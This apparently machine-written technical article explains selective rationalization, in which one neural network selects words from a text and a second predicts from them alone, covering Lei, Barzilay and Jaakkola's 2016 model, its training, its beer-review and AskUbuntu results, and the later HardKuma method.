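# Selective Rationalization: Neural Networks That Choose the Text Behind Their Predictions

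## What a rationale is and why selecting one counts as a built-in explanation

Selective rationalization is a way of building neural networks so that every prediction comes with the part of the input it is based on. One network selects a small part of a text, and a second network makes the prediction from that part alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design. It is still in use, and Dai and Goebel built it from BERT, a common language network, and from image classifiers in *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026).

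Take an invented beer review of three sentences:

> Pours a cloudy amber with a thin white head. Smells of ripe peach and fresh bread, really inviting. Feels watery and goes flat fast.

The task is to predict the score that the reviewer gave the beer's smell. An ordinary neural network would take in all 24 words and return a number, say 4.5 stars out of 5. Nothing in that output would show whether the number came from the peach, the white head or the watery feel. A rationalizer splits the job. Its first network, the generator, assigns a one or a zero to each word, and this list of ones and zeros is the mask. Suppose the ones fall on "ripe peach and fresh bread, really inviting". Those seven words are the rationale, and the other 17 are the complement. The second network, the predictor, receives the seven words and returns the score. (Lei and colleagues call this second network the encoder.)

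A rationale in this sense is always an extract from the input, and is unrelated to the "rationales" that chatbots write. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates highlights, which come from the input, from free-text explanations and from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out steps before its answer. A rationale cannot contain an invented reason, because every word of it comes from the review. It also contains no argument, so the seven words show the text the predictor had available but not how it got from "peach" and "bread" to 4.5 stars.

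### The selection problem

Write the input as X = (X₁, …, Xₙ), where each of the n words is a vector of numbers, and write the label as Y. The mask M has one entry per word, each zero or one. The rationale is then

Z = M ⊙ X = (M₁X₁, …, MₙXₙ),

where ⊙ stands for multiplication position by position. A word with a one keeps its vector, and a word with a zero turns into a vector of zeros. The generator computes M from X, so each review gets its own mask.

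Which mask is best? Most work in the field answers with the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, which Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, describe as almost the default choice. Mutual information, I(Y;Z), measures how far knowledge of Z reduces uncertainty about Y. Under the criterion, the best rationale within a length limit is the one that tells most about the label:

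maximise I(Y; M ⊙ X) over M, subject to Σ Mᵢ ≤ s and Σ |Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁| ≤ c.

The limit s caps the number of selected words. The limit c caps the number of places where the mask switches between zero and one, which limits how fragmented the selection can be. The peach rationale has two switches, whereas seven words scattered singly through a long review would have fourteen. In practice, many systems replace these hard limits with penalties in the training loss.

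Mutual information between a label and a stretch of English is not something anyone can compute directly. A standard identity gets around this:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

H(Y), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty about the label before seeing any text, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known. H(Y) depends only on how common each label is, so the choice of mask doesn't change it. Maximising I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) is therefore the same as minimising H(Y|Z). In practice, the predictor's cross-entropy loss stands in for H(Y|Z). This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the correct label. It is never lower than H(Y|Z), and the two are equal when the predictor's probabilities are exactly right. Training both networks together to reduce prediction error is therefore also a search for the most informative rationale.

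If the smell score is turned into a binary label, high or low, with half the reviews in each class, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the rationale points to the correct label 90% of the time in both classes, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The rationale therefore carries about 0.53 bits, little more than half of the available information. For the loss to match this entropy, the predictor must also be well calibrated. If it put 99% on each of its answers but was right only 90% of the time, its loss would be 0.68 bits, and the same rationale would appear to carry only 0.32. During training, how informative a rationale appears therefore depends on the current predictor.

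The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the criterion. Suppose that "ripe peach and fresh bread" and "really inviting" each point to the right label 90% of the time, and that for a given label the two err independently. Either phrase alone provides 0.53 bits of information about the label, and adding the other provides only 0.21 more. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in trained predictors. Once most of the true rationale is selected, adding the rest hardly lowers the loss, so training does little to make the generator select it.

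The search is hard because n words allow 2ⁿ masks. For the 24-word review, that is about 16.8 million. The reviews that Lei and colleagues used average 145 words, which gives roughly 4.5 × 10⁴³. Limiting the rationale to 14 of those 145 words still leaves more than 10¹⁹ choices. Requiring the 14 words to be consecutive would leave only 132, but then a rationale could never join two separate remarks. The training data also contain only reviews and scores, with no marks on the words that matter. In 2007, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko trained on rationales marked by people to improve a classifier's accuracy, whereas Lei and colleagues set out to find rationales without any such marks.

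The generator learns only from the quality of the final prediction, and it is unclear from a bad prediction whether the generator chose the wrong words or the predictor made poor use of the right ones. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem because the generator needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs sensible selections to become competent.

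### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness

*Being informative* is a loose standard, and *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) replaces it with separate conditions. Sufficiency is the property that the rationale alone predicts the label as well as the whole input does:

p(Y|Z) = p(Y|X).

Comprehensiveness is the property that the complement holds little information about the label. With Zᶜ for the complement and h for a constant margin, the requirement reads

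H(Y|Zᶜ) ≥ H(Y|Z) + h.

Compactness means the rationale stays within the limits s and c from the selection problem. Without this requirement, the other conditions would be useless because the whole review would qualify as a rationale.

A rationale can easily be sufficient without being comprehensive. In the invented review, the words "really inviting" might be enough to predict the smell score. The peach and the bread would then stay in the complement, and another reader could predict the same high score from them. Someone who saw only the two-word rationale would know what the predictor had received but might wrongly conclude that the review contains nothing else in favour of the smell.

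MMI covers only part of this, because its objective does not include the complement. The generator computes Z from X, so the rationale cannot carry more information about the label than the full text does, and it carries exactly as much when sufficiency holds. Maximising I(Y;Z) therefore favours sufficiency, within the limits that compactness sets.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, turned sufficiency and comprehensiveness into scores for trained models. Its comprehensiveness score is the drop in the probability of the predicted label when the rationale is deleted from the input. If a model gives "high" a probability of 0.92 on the full review and 0.35 on the review without the seven words, the score is 0.57. The score describes one model's behaviour, while the entropy condition above concerns the relation between text and label, whatever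 the model. If a model ignores the bread, for example, a rationale that omits it can score well and still fail the entropy condition.

### Built-in explanation, post hoc explanation and attention

Explanations of neural networks are usually post hoc, meaning that a separate computation produces them for a model that was not trained to explain itself. LIME, one of the best-known methods, feeds the model many altered copies of the review and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The simple model's weights serve as importance scores for the words. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to small changes in each word's vector. Post hoc methods are popular largely because they work on models that already exist.

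Post hoc methods have a weakness, which is that their scores are estimates. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes these methods as relying on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's own computation. "Peach" may get a high score even if the model made little use of it. Deleting words creates another problem, because a review with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's reaction to it may not reveal much about how the model normally works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of a faithful attribution, which requires the scores to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model in ways that training covered. A rationalizer has an advantage here because its predictor has received masked text from the start, although only with the masks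 that its own generator produced.

The words with the highest attention weights can be an unreliable rationale, even though they look easier to obtain. An attention layer gives each word a weight, with the weights summing to one, and uses them to average the word vectors. A small weight is not zero, and *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) points out that a word with a low weight can still change the prediction significantly. DeYoung and colleagues add that the weights usually apply to vectors into which earlier layers have already mixed the surrounding words, so a heavy weight on "inviting" may pass along information about "watery".

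Experiments support the suspicion. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), two very different sets of attention weights on the same text gave effectively the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" how important parts of the input are but is not a reliable indicator. The question is still disputed. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) maintain that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect, and they isolate a component of the attention matrices that plays a causal role in the output. However, their defence applies only to that component and not to the raw weights that people tend to display as highlights.

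The case for rationalizers is strong because the zeros in the mask make the prediction depend only on Z. If the mask stays fixed, changing "watery" to "creamy" in the invented review leaves the predictor's input identical, so the score cannot change. Rewriting all 17 words of the complement would have the same result. Researchers call this assurance that the predictor never received the unselected words "certification of exclusion", or, in plainer terms, it is a guarantee of exclusion.

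The predictor sees only the rationale, so words outside it cannot affect the prediction. This guarantee is unusual for a neural network. It follows from the architecture, so it needs no sampling, has no margin of error, and holds for untested reviews, wrong predictions and even badly trained predictors. A post hoc score near zero shows only that a word had little effect on the samples someone tried. The guarantee helps people who have to check decisions, for example in a hospital, because someone who reads a seven-word rationale has read everything the predictor received. If a high smell score is based on "Feels watery", they can see the mistake. The explanation is built in, in the sense that it is the predictor's actual input and no second procedure has to reconstruct it.

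However, a rationalizer explains only its own predictions, so anyone who wants to understand a classifier already in use would have to replace it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. Critics of rationalizers object that the generator reads the whole review and that its choice of words goes unexplained.

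### Faithfulness, plausibility and how to score a rationale

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that explanation research had often blurred: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people regard as the reason. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would do better with this system because they could use the nicer-looking highlights to judge when to trust it, yet the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its answers. A plausible explanation that is not faithful is dangerous, as in their example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

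Human judgement therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because people who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. People can judge plausibility, but a more plausible explanation is not always more faithful. Sun compared several kinds of highlights and found that those built from pairs of text spans showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotation and comprehensiveness, which she treats as one aspect of faithfulness. For example, a rationalizer that predicts a smell score from "Feels watery" shows exactly what the predictor received, but no human reader would accept those words as the reason for the score.

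Because the design already guarantees that unselected words are excluded, researchers have mostly measured plausibility, usually on beer reviews. Users of the website BeerAdvocate rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate (mouthfeel), taste and overall quality from 0 to 5 stars and explain their ratings in prose. Lei and colleagues took a dataset of about 1.5 million of these reviews from earlier work. The dataset is valuable because in 994 of the reviews, used only for testing, each sentence is labelled with the aspect or aspects it covers. The labels record what a sentence is about, not which words justify the score, so in the invented review all nine words of the second sentence would count as marked, including "of" and "and". The task is fairly easy in that reviewers often deal with an aspect in a single clear sentence, but tricky in that a beer's ratings tend to rise and fall together.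 Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invariant Rationalization* that remarks about the palate can predict the smell score.

Precision, recall and F1 measure how closely a rationale matches the words that people marked. Suppose the generator selects "fresh bread, really inviting" and "Feels watery". Four of these six words are in the smell sentence, so precision, the share of selected words that people marked, is 4/6, or 67%. Recall, the share of marked words that the generator selected, is 4/9, or 44%. Rationale F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), or 53%. The seven-word rationale from the start of the section has a precision of 100%, a recall of 78% and an F1 of 88%. Precision alone would be a poor guide, because a generator that selected only the word "inviting" would have perfect precision but an F1 of 20%.

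The number of words a model selects limits how well its rationales can score. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2016 design, now usually called RNP, on the smell reviews. With 10.0% of the words selected, it reached a precision of 81.3%, a recall of 52.4% and an F1 of 63.7%. The marked sentences make up 15.6% of the words in these test reviews, so a 10% selection can reach a recall of at most about 64% and an F1 of at most about 78%, which makes the result respectable.

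With 20.7% of the words selected, the ceiling rises to about 86%, but the score fell to 49.8%. Recall rose by less than six points while precision dropped to 43.6%, so the longer rationales consisted mostly of words from outside the smell sentences. Two systems are therefore comparable only when they select about the same amount of text. Each figure also comes from a single random seed. Of the annotated smell reviews in the test set, 848 are positive and 29 are negative, so an F1 score on this task almost entirely measures how well a system explains why a beer smells good.

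## The first neural rationalizer, by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016)

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the design that later papers call RNP. They presented it in Austin, Texas, in November 2016 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. They required a rationale to be short and sufficient. They assumed that short selections are interpretable, without testing whether readers understand them, and concentrated on making them predict well.

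### From review to rating

The generator is built on recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and carries along a vector, its state, that summarises what it has read so far. One network reads the review forwards and another reads it backwards. At word i, the forward state fᵢ covers everything up to that word, and the backward state gᵢ covers everything from the end of the review back to it. The generator joins the two states and computes the probability of selecting the word:

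pᵢ = σ(w · [fᵢ; gᵢ] + b).

The values of w and b come from training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the states include the context, "inviting" can get a high probability in a sentence about smell and a low one in a sentence about the pub.

Lei and colleagues built two versions of the generator. In the independent version, each word's entry in the mask is a separate draw, like the toss of a weighted coin, so the probability of a whole mask is a product:

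p(M|X) = p(M₁|X) · p(M₂|X) · … · p(Mₙ|X).

Separate draws are bad at producing phrases. Suppose each of the seven words in "ripe peach and fresh bread, really inviting" has a probability of 0.5. The full phrase then comes up in only one sample out of 128, and most samples contain fragments such as "peach fresh really". The recurrent version fixes this with a further state, sᵢ₋₁, that summarises the choices made so far:

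pᵢ = σ(w · [fᵢ; gᵢ; sᵢ₋₁] + b).

After each draw, the network updates s with the result. Once "ripe" is in the rationale, the probability of "peach" can rise to nearly one, so the generator can select the whole phrase in half of its samples and none of it in the other half. It can also avoid selecting a word it already selected from an earlier sentence.

The predictor is another recurrent network. It reads only the selected words, and a sigmoid turns its last state into a rating between 0 and 1, the range to which Lei and colleagues had rescaled the star ratings. All of these networks use a recurrent unit with a gate that sets, for each word, how much of a running average to keep and how much of the new word to add, so a filler word can leave the average almost unchanged. The system is tiny by current standards, with 323,000 or 358,000 parameters in the generator, depending on the version.

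### What a mask costs

For one review and one sampled mask, the cost is

cost(M, X, Y) = (Ŷ − Y)² + λ₁ Σ Mᵢ + λ₂ Σ |Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁|,

where Ŷ is the predicted rating and Y the reviewer's own. (If the model predicts several ratings at once, the squared errors add up.) The λ₁ term charges for every selected word, and the λ₂ term charges for every switch between selected and unselected. These two penalties take the place of the hard limits s and c in the selection problem. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues tried λ₁ = 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004, and always set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

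With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, we can compare the seven-word peach phrase, which has two switches, with seven scattered words, which have fourteen.

- Contiguous: 7 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0033
- Scattered: 7 × 0.0003 + 14 × 0.0006 = 0.0105

The scattered mask gives a lower training objective only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.0072. A reduction of that size is equivalent to fully correcting a prediction that was off by 0.42 stars, so training strongly pushes the generator toward selecting phrases.

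The penalties also encourage it to select some words that are useless for prediction. Leaving a gap between two selected phrases adds two switches, or 4λ₁, to the penalty, while filling the gap adds λ₁ per word. Filling a gap of up to three words therefore lowers the total loss, unless the extra words make the prediction worse. If "peach" and "fresh bread" are both in the rationale, the "and" between them will tend to be in it too, even though it carries no information about the smell.

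### Learning from sampled masks

The generator draws its masks at random, so training minimises the expected cost, which is the average over all possible masks weighted by their probabilities:

J = Σ p(M|X) · cost(M, X, Y), summed over all M.

For a 145-word review, the sum has 2¹⁴⁵ terms, too many to compute directly. One shortcut is to draw a single mask and use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the cost. This works for the predictor because, with the mask fixed, its output changes smoothly with its parameters.

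It fails for the generator. Suppose the probability for "peach" is 0.60. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.35, and selects the word because 0.35 is below 0.60. If a small change in the parameters raises the probability to 0.61, the same draw still selects "peach". The predictor's input and the cost stay the same, so the derivative is zero. The cost changes only if the probability falls below 0.35, and then it jumps. *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017) describes the same obstacle for discrete sampling in general, where the objective has discontinuities and its gradient with respect to the parameters is zero.

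Lei and colleagues get around the problem by differentiating the probabilities instead of the mask. Let θ stand for the generator's parameters. For a fixed mask the cost does not depend on θ, so

∂J/∂θ = Σ cost(M, X, Y) · ∂p(M|X)/∂θ.

This is still a sum over every mask. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∂log p/∂θ = (1/p) · ∂p/∂θ, so p · ∂log p/∂θ can replace ∂p/∂θ:

∂J/∂θ = Σ p(M|X) · cost(M, X, Y) · ∂log p(M|X)/∂θ.

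Now every term has the weight p(M|X), which makes the sum an average over the masks that the generator itself produces. A sample can estimate an average. Training draws N masks, M⁽¹⁾ to M⁽ᴺ⁾, and uses

∂J/∂θ ≈ (1/N) Σ cost(M⁽ᵏ⁾, X, Y) · ∂log p(M⁽ᵏ⁾|X)/∂θ.

This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. In his thesis defence slides, *Interpretable Neural Models for NLP*, Lei (2017) compares the review to the situation, the mask to the action, and the cost to the reward.

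The estimate is correct on average, but any single one can be far off. In the independent version, let uᵢ be the number that goes into the sigmoid for word i. The derivative of log p(M|X) with respect to uᵢ is then simply Mᵢ − pᵢ. Suppose that "peach" has a probability of 0.5, and that the cost is 0.02 with the word and 0.06 without it. The true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.06) = −0.01, and since training moves against the gradient, it should make "peach" more likely. The two possible samples give:

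- "Peach" selected: 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.01
- "Peach" left out: 0.06 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.03

The average is −0.01, as it should be. But half of the time the estimate is +0.01, and training makes a useful word less likely just after selecting it. This happens because the cost is always positive, so training lowers the probability of every mask it samples. Good masks become more probable only because training lowers the probability of bad masks more.

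A simple remedy is to subtract a typical cost, here 0.04, before multiplying. Both samples then give −0.01. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes such corrections as a way to reduce the high variance that slows the estimator's convergence. Lei and colleagues mentioned variance reduction only as a possible addition, and Lei still listed it as future work in January 2017.

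Subtracting a constant would not remove all the noise in a real review, because one number, the cost, has to serve as feedback for 145 choices at once. If the mask contains "peach" and also a misleading remark about the palate, the high cost counts against both. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) attributes the high variance to the estimator's using only the value of a function and ignoring its gradient. Here, the predictor's gradient could indicate which selected words pushed the rating up or down, but REINFORCE does not use it. *Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2016) adds that with D hidden variables, at least D samples are needed to capture how the function varies in every direction. That would mean 145 masks for an average beer review, while Lei and colleagues describe sampling "a few". Training can still succeed because the errors partly cancel over tens of thousands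 of reviews.

The learning curves are consistent with this. For the smell aspect, both versions of the generator had low precision in the early epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and improved sharply after a few epochs of exploration. The recurrent version generally learned faster, but the two reached similar precision by the end.

### Removing the correlation between ratings

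Lei and colleagues threw out most of the data before training the models for single aspects. In the full set of about 1.58 million reviews, the ratings for pairs of aspects have an average correlation of 63.5%, and the highest correlation, between taste and the overall score, is 79.1%. They worried that such strong correlation would confuse the model, because a generator can also achieve a low loss for smell by selecting remarks about the palate.

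They built a separate training set for each aspect. For smell, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the smell rating from the other four ratings, then picked the reviews with the largest prediction errors until the correlation within the selected set rose dramatically. This procedure keeps reviews like the invented one in the previous section, which describes an excellent smell and a poor palate. In such reviews, remarks about the palate predict the smell rating poorly, so the generator has to find the sentence about smell. Each set contains 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, between 5% and 6% of the total.

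This is a sensible way to find out whether the architecture can work, but it makes the task much easier than the one most users would face. It also depends on having the other four ratings. A hospital that wants to predict one diagnosis may have no record of the factors that correlate with it, so it couldn't filter them out. Even with the ratings, the method did not work for taste, which still had a correlation of more than 50% with the overall score, so Lei and colleagues left it out of the experiment.

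The experiment therefore does not show how well the generator selects text after training on ordinary reviews. Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019), in *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*, report an average correlation of 27.2% in the filtered data and object that such data do not reflect the real distribution. They note that the 2016 models did significantly worse after training on the original reviews. Chang and colleagues later made correlated data the main test of their own method. Filtering also cannot prevent every false correlation. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that the generator and predictor can create one between the selected text and the label during training, even when the two are unrelated in the original data.

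### Results on the beer reviews

Lei and colleagues first tested a predictor on the full text. Their recurrent network, trained on 260,000 reviews, had a mean squared error of 0.0087, which corresponds to a typical error of a little under half a star. A bigram SVM, a linear classifier that gives a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words, had an error of 0.0154 when trained on the same amount of data and 0.0100 when trained on all 1.58 million reviews. They then trained the generator and predictor together to predict all the ratings at once. The error came close to the recurrent network's full-text error with only a small part of each review selected, which supports the claim that short rationales can be sufficient.

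Lei and colleagues used the 994 annotated reviews to test whether the rationales were about the right thing. The annotations come from *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012) and were hard to get. Mechanical Turk crowdworkers agreed with the researchers' own labels in only about 30% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. McAuley and colleagues then recruited two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. Both labelled the same 1,000 reviews independently and reached a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Lei and colleagues chose the best training epoch by the loss on separate reviews without annotations, so the annotations did not influence that choice.

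The table shows precision in per cent, followed in brackets by the share of words selected. The last row is a rough baseline for random selection, calculated from the word counts in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, where the marked text averages 22.6, 18.4 and 13.4 words out of 126.8.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent generator | 96.3 (14%) | 95.1 (7%) | 80.2 (7%) |
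| Independent generator | 94.8 (13%) | 93.8 (7%) | 79.3 (7%) |
| Attention model | 80.6 (13%) | 88.4 (7%) | 65.3 (7%) |
| Bigram SVM | 38.3 (13%) | 21.6 (7%) | 24.9 (7%) |
| Random words | about 18 | about 15 | about 11 |

The SVM selects the words and word pairs with the highest weights. For smell, its selections are hardly better than random, probably because praise such as "excellent" has a high weight wherever it appears, and most of a review is not about smell. Relative to random selection, the recurrent generator does best on palate of the three aspects, though it looks weakest there because reviewers write less about palate. It beats the independent version by only 0.9 to 1.5 points.

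The lead over attention is large for appearance and palate, at about 15 points each, and smaller for smell. Part of it probably comes from the penalties, which favour short, unbroken selections. Lei and colleagues describe no such term in the attention model's training. Unbroken selections have an advantage under this measure because if a generator selects an informative word in the smell sentence along with its neighbours, the neighbours usually count as correct too.

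Precision here depends only on which sentence a word comes from, so a generator that selected "Smells of" in the invented review would score 100%, even though these two words fit a one-star beer as well as a five-star one. A smell rationale containing 7% of the words can cover at most about half of the marked text, and Lei and colleagues did not report recall. They also did not report prediction errors for the single-aspect models in the table, so the evidence that short rationales suffice comes from different models than the evidence that rationales come from the right sentences.

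### Finding similar questions on AskUbuntu

The paper's other experiment judges rationales by how useful they are, rather than against sentence labels. Users of AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, often ask questions that others have asked before. Lei, Joshi and colleagues (2015), in *Semi-supervised Question Retrieval with Gated Convolutions*, had turned finding similar questions into a ranking task. For each of 200 test questions, a search engine supplies 20 candidates, of which 5.5 on average are similar, and the model has to rank those first. Titles average 6.7 words and bodies 59.7, and the bodies are full of details about one person's computer. A good rationale should include only the words that describe the problem.

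Here the predictor turns the selected words of a question into a vector, and the model ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between vectors. The score is mean average precision (MAP), which averages the precision at each position where a similar question appears, first for each test question and then over all test questions. If the model ranked a question's two similar candidates first and fourth, the average precision for that question would be (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 75%.

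| Text used | Share of words | MAP, development set | MAP, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full title | 10.1% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Full body | 89.9% | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Independent generator | 9.7% | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Independent generator | 19.7% | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Recurrent generator | 11.6% | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Recurrent generator | 32.8% | 56.5 | 55.6 |

With 11.6% of the words, the recurrent generator did better than the full body, so it must have discarded much of the noise. But the gains were modest. On the test set, the best run scored 55.6 using about a third of the text. This was 2.6 points above the full body, while the titles scored 7 points above it. Lei and colleagues say the rationales reach 56.5, close to the titles, but that score is from the development set, which they used to choose among runs. The independent generator's longer rationales did slightly worse than the full body.

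The generator's input included both the title and the body, so it could have selected exactly the title, about 10% of the words, but it did not settle on that selection. On the development set, doing so would have gained only 0.4 points over the 11.6% run, so the training data may have done little to favor the title. Lei and colleagues also found that the body can hold useful information that the title lacks. Some rationales contain error messages, which seldom appear in titles but are very useful for finding someone with the same problem. They nonetheless treated the title score as an upper bound. This is contradicted by the 2015 study, where one model scored 58.2 with titles alone and 60.7 with titles and bodies together. In the same study, BM25, a standard word-matching formula, scored 56.0, slightly more than the best rationales.

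In his defence slides, Lei also reports applying the method to hospital pathology reports of more than 1,000 words. Convolutional networks, which look for patterns in short runs of words, replaced the recurrent ones in both the generator and the predictor. The F-score for classifying the reports was 98% for invasive ductal carcinoma, 97% for lobular carcinoma in situ and 84% for lymphovascular invasion. These scores measure only the predicted diagnosis labels, and the slides give examples of the rationales but no scores for them.

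### Why later versions changed the training

The 2016 system was hard to train. *SPECTRA* (2021), a paper on a later rationalizer, reports that the system and its variants needed a "cumbersome hyperparameter search" and tended to select either the whole text or nothing. The size of the penalties may explain this. If every word of a 145-word review starts with a probability of 0.5, the first masks have about 72 selected words and 72 switches. With λ₁ = 0.0003, the penalty is then about 0.065, more than seven times the squared error of the trained full-text predictor. The generator can reduce its loss quickly by dropping words, before the predictor has learned which ones are useful. If the penalties are much smaller, they put little pressure on the generator to leave anything out.

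Results also vary from run to run. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) reports two rationalizers trained with REINFORCE on beer reviews, each with five random seeds. Their F1 overlap with human rationales ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 for one and from 0.18 to 0.42 for the other. This spread makes it risky to judge the method by a single run, though neither rationalizer is an exact copy of the 2016 system.

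Most later papers that use RNP as a baseline have changed the recipe. In the version that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, describe, the task is classification and cross-entropy replaces the squared error. The length penalty becomes

λ₁ · |(number selected)/n − α|,

where α is a target share of the words. With α at 10%, selecting nothing and selecting everything both cost more than selecting a tenth of the review, which discourages both kinds of collapse. REINFORCE has usually given way to the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of the random draw that lets gradients reach the generator. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) adopted it for "fast and stable convergence". An RNP score in a recent table therefore usually describes the 2016 architecture with a different loss, a different length penalty and a different gradient.

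## HardKuma (2019) and other ways to train a yes-or-no selection

A generator can use the predictor's gradient, which REINFORCE ignores, only if its mask entries can change by small amounts. This conflicts with the mask's purpose, because the mask hides a word from the predictor only when that word's entry is exactly zero.

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) avoids the conflict with a random variable called HardKuma. It takes values from 0 to 1, with a positive probability of being exactly 0 and of being exactly 1, and gradients still pass through it to the generator.

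### Draw, stretch, clip

The first step is a draw from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Two positive parameters, a and b, set its shape, and the generator computes a pair of them for every word. The probability that a draw falls below k is

F(k; a, b) = 1 − (1 − k^a)^b.

This formula is easy to invert, so a computer can pick a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and turn it into a Kumaraswamy draw k. It then stretches the range so that it runs from l, a little below 0, to r, a little above 1, and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

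- Draw: k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)
- Stretch: t = l + (r − l)k
- Clip: M = min(1, max(0, t))

With a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, a setting that Bastings and colleagues use as an illustration, three values of u give:

| u | k | t | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The entry is exactly zero whenever t is not positive, which means whenever k is at most −l/(r − l) = 0.1/1.2, or 0.0833. The chance of that is

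P(M = 0) = F(0.0833; 0.5, 0.5) = 1 − √(1 − √0.0833) ≈ 0.157.

The same calculation at the upper end gives a 0.206 chance of drawing exactly 1. The other 64% of draws land in between, and only these draws train the generator on prediction error. In the middle row of the table, a small change in a or b changes k, t and M, and therefore the predictor's output. In the other two rows, M does not change, so the derivative is zero, as with a coin toss. As the generator becomes more confident about a word, fewer draws land in between, so this part of the training signal weakens.

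The mask is therefore not strictly yes-or-no. At test time, the system picks the most probable outcome for each word (zero, one or something in between) without sampling. If the outcome is in between, it uses the mean of the Kumaraswamy distribution. A word with a = b = 0.5 would reach the predictor at 0.53 of its normal strength. Words with a zero are still guaranteed to be excluded, but highlighting the remaining words doesn't show how much of each one the predictor received.

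### Asking for a length

Lei and colleagues charged a fixed price for each selected word and had to find out by trial which price led to which length. With HardKuma, the expected length has a formula:

E[length] = Σ (1 − P(Mᵢ = 0)) = Σ (1 − F(−l/(r − l); aᵢ, bᵢ)).

The expected length can be computed without sampling, and its gradient is exact. If every word in a 145-word review had a = b = 0.5, the expected length would be 145 × 0.843, or about 122 words. To reduce this to 7% of the review, about ten words, training has to raise the average chance of an exact zero to 93%. A similar formula gives the expected number of switches. Both formulas assume that the words' draws are independent. In the beer experiments each draw depends on the earlier ones, so Bastings and colleagues compute each term given the choices sampled so far.

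To hold the length at a target s, they train with

max over λ, min over both networks: prediction loss + λ(E[length] − s).

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that is adjusted during training along with the model's parameters. While rationales are longer than s, the bracket is positive and λ rises, which increases the penalty for selecting words. When rationales become too short, λ falls. Bastings and colleagues tried the same method on their reimplementation of the 2016 system, where it led to instabilities such as the selection of every word. They still chose the penalty weight for switches by hand.

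On the annotated beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. The reimplemented 2016 system scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% when selecting the same share of words (13%, 7% and 7%). Only the gain on palate is large, and the paper gives one figure per aspect without showing how much results varied between runs. For all aspects together, HardKuma had a lower prediction error when the rationales were short, but the difference shrank as they got longer.

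The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a harder test of sufficiency, because its texts are single sentences and the model must choose among five classes, from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the words, HardKuma classified 45.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 42.2% for the REINFORCE version and 47.4% for a network given every word. People have also rated the sentiment of individual words in this dataset. Many of the words that the generator dropped were rated neutral, and HardKuma dropped relatively more neutral words than the REINFORCE version.

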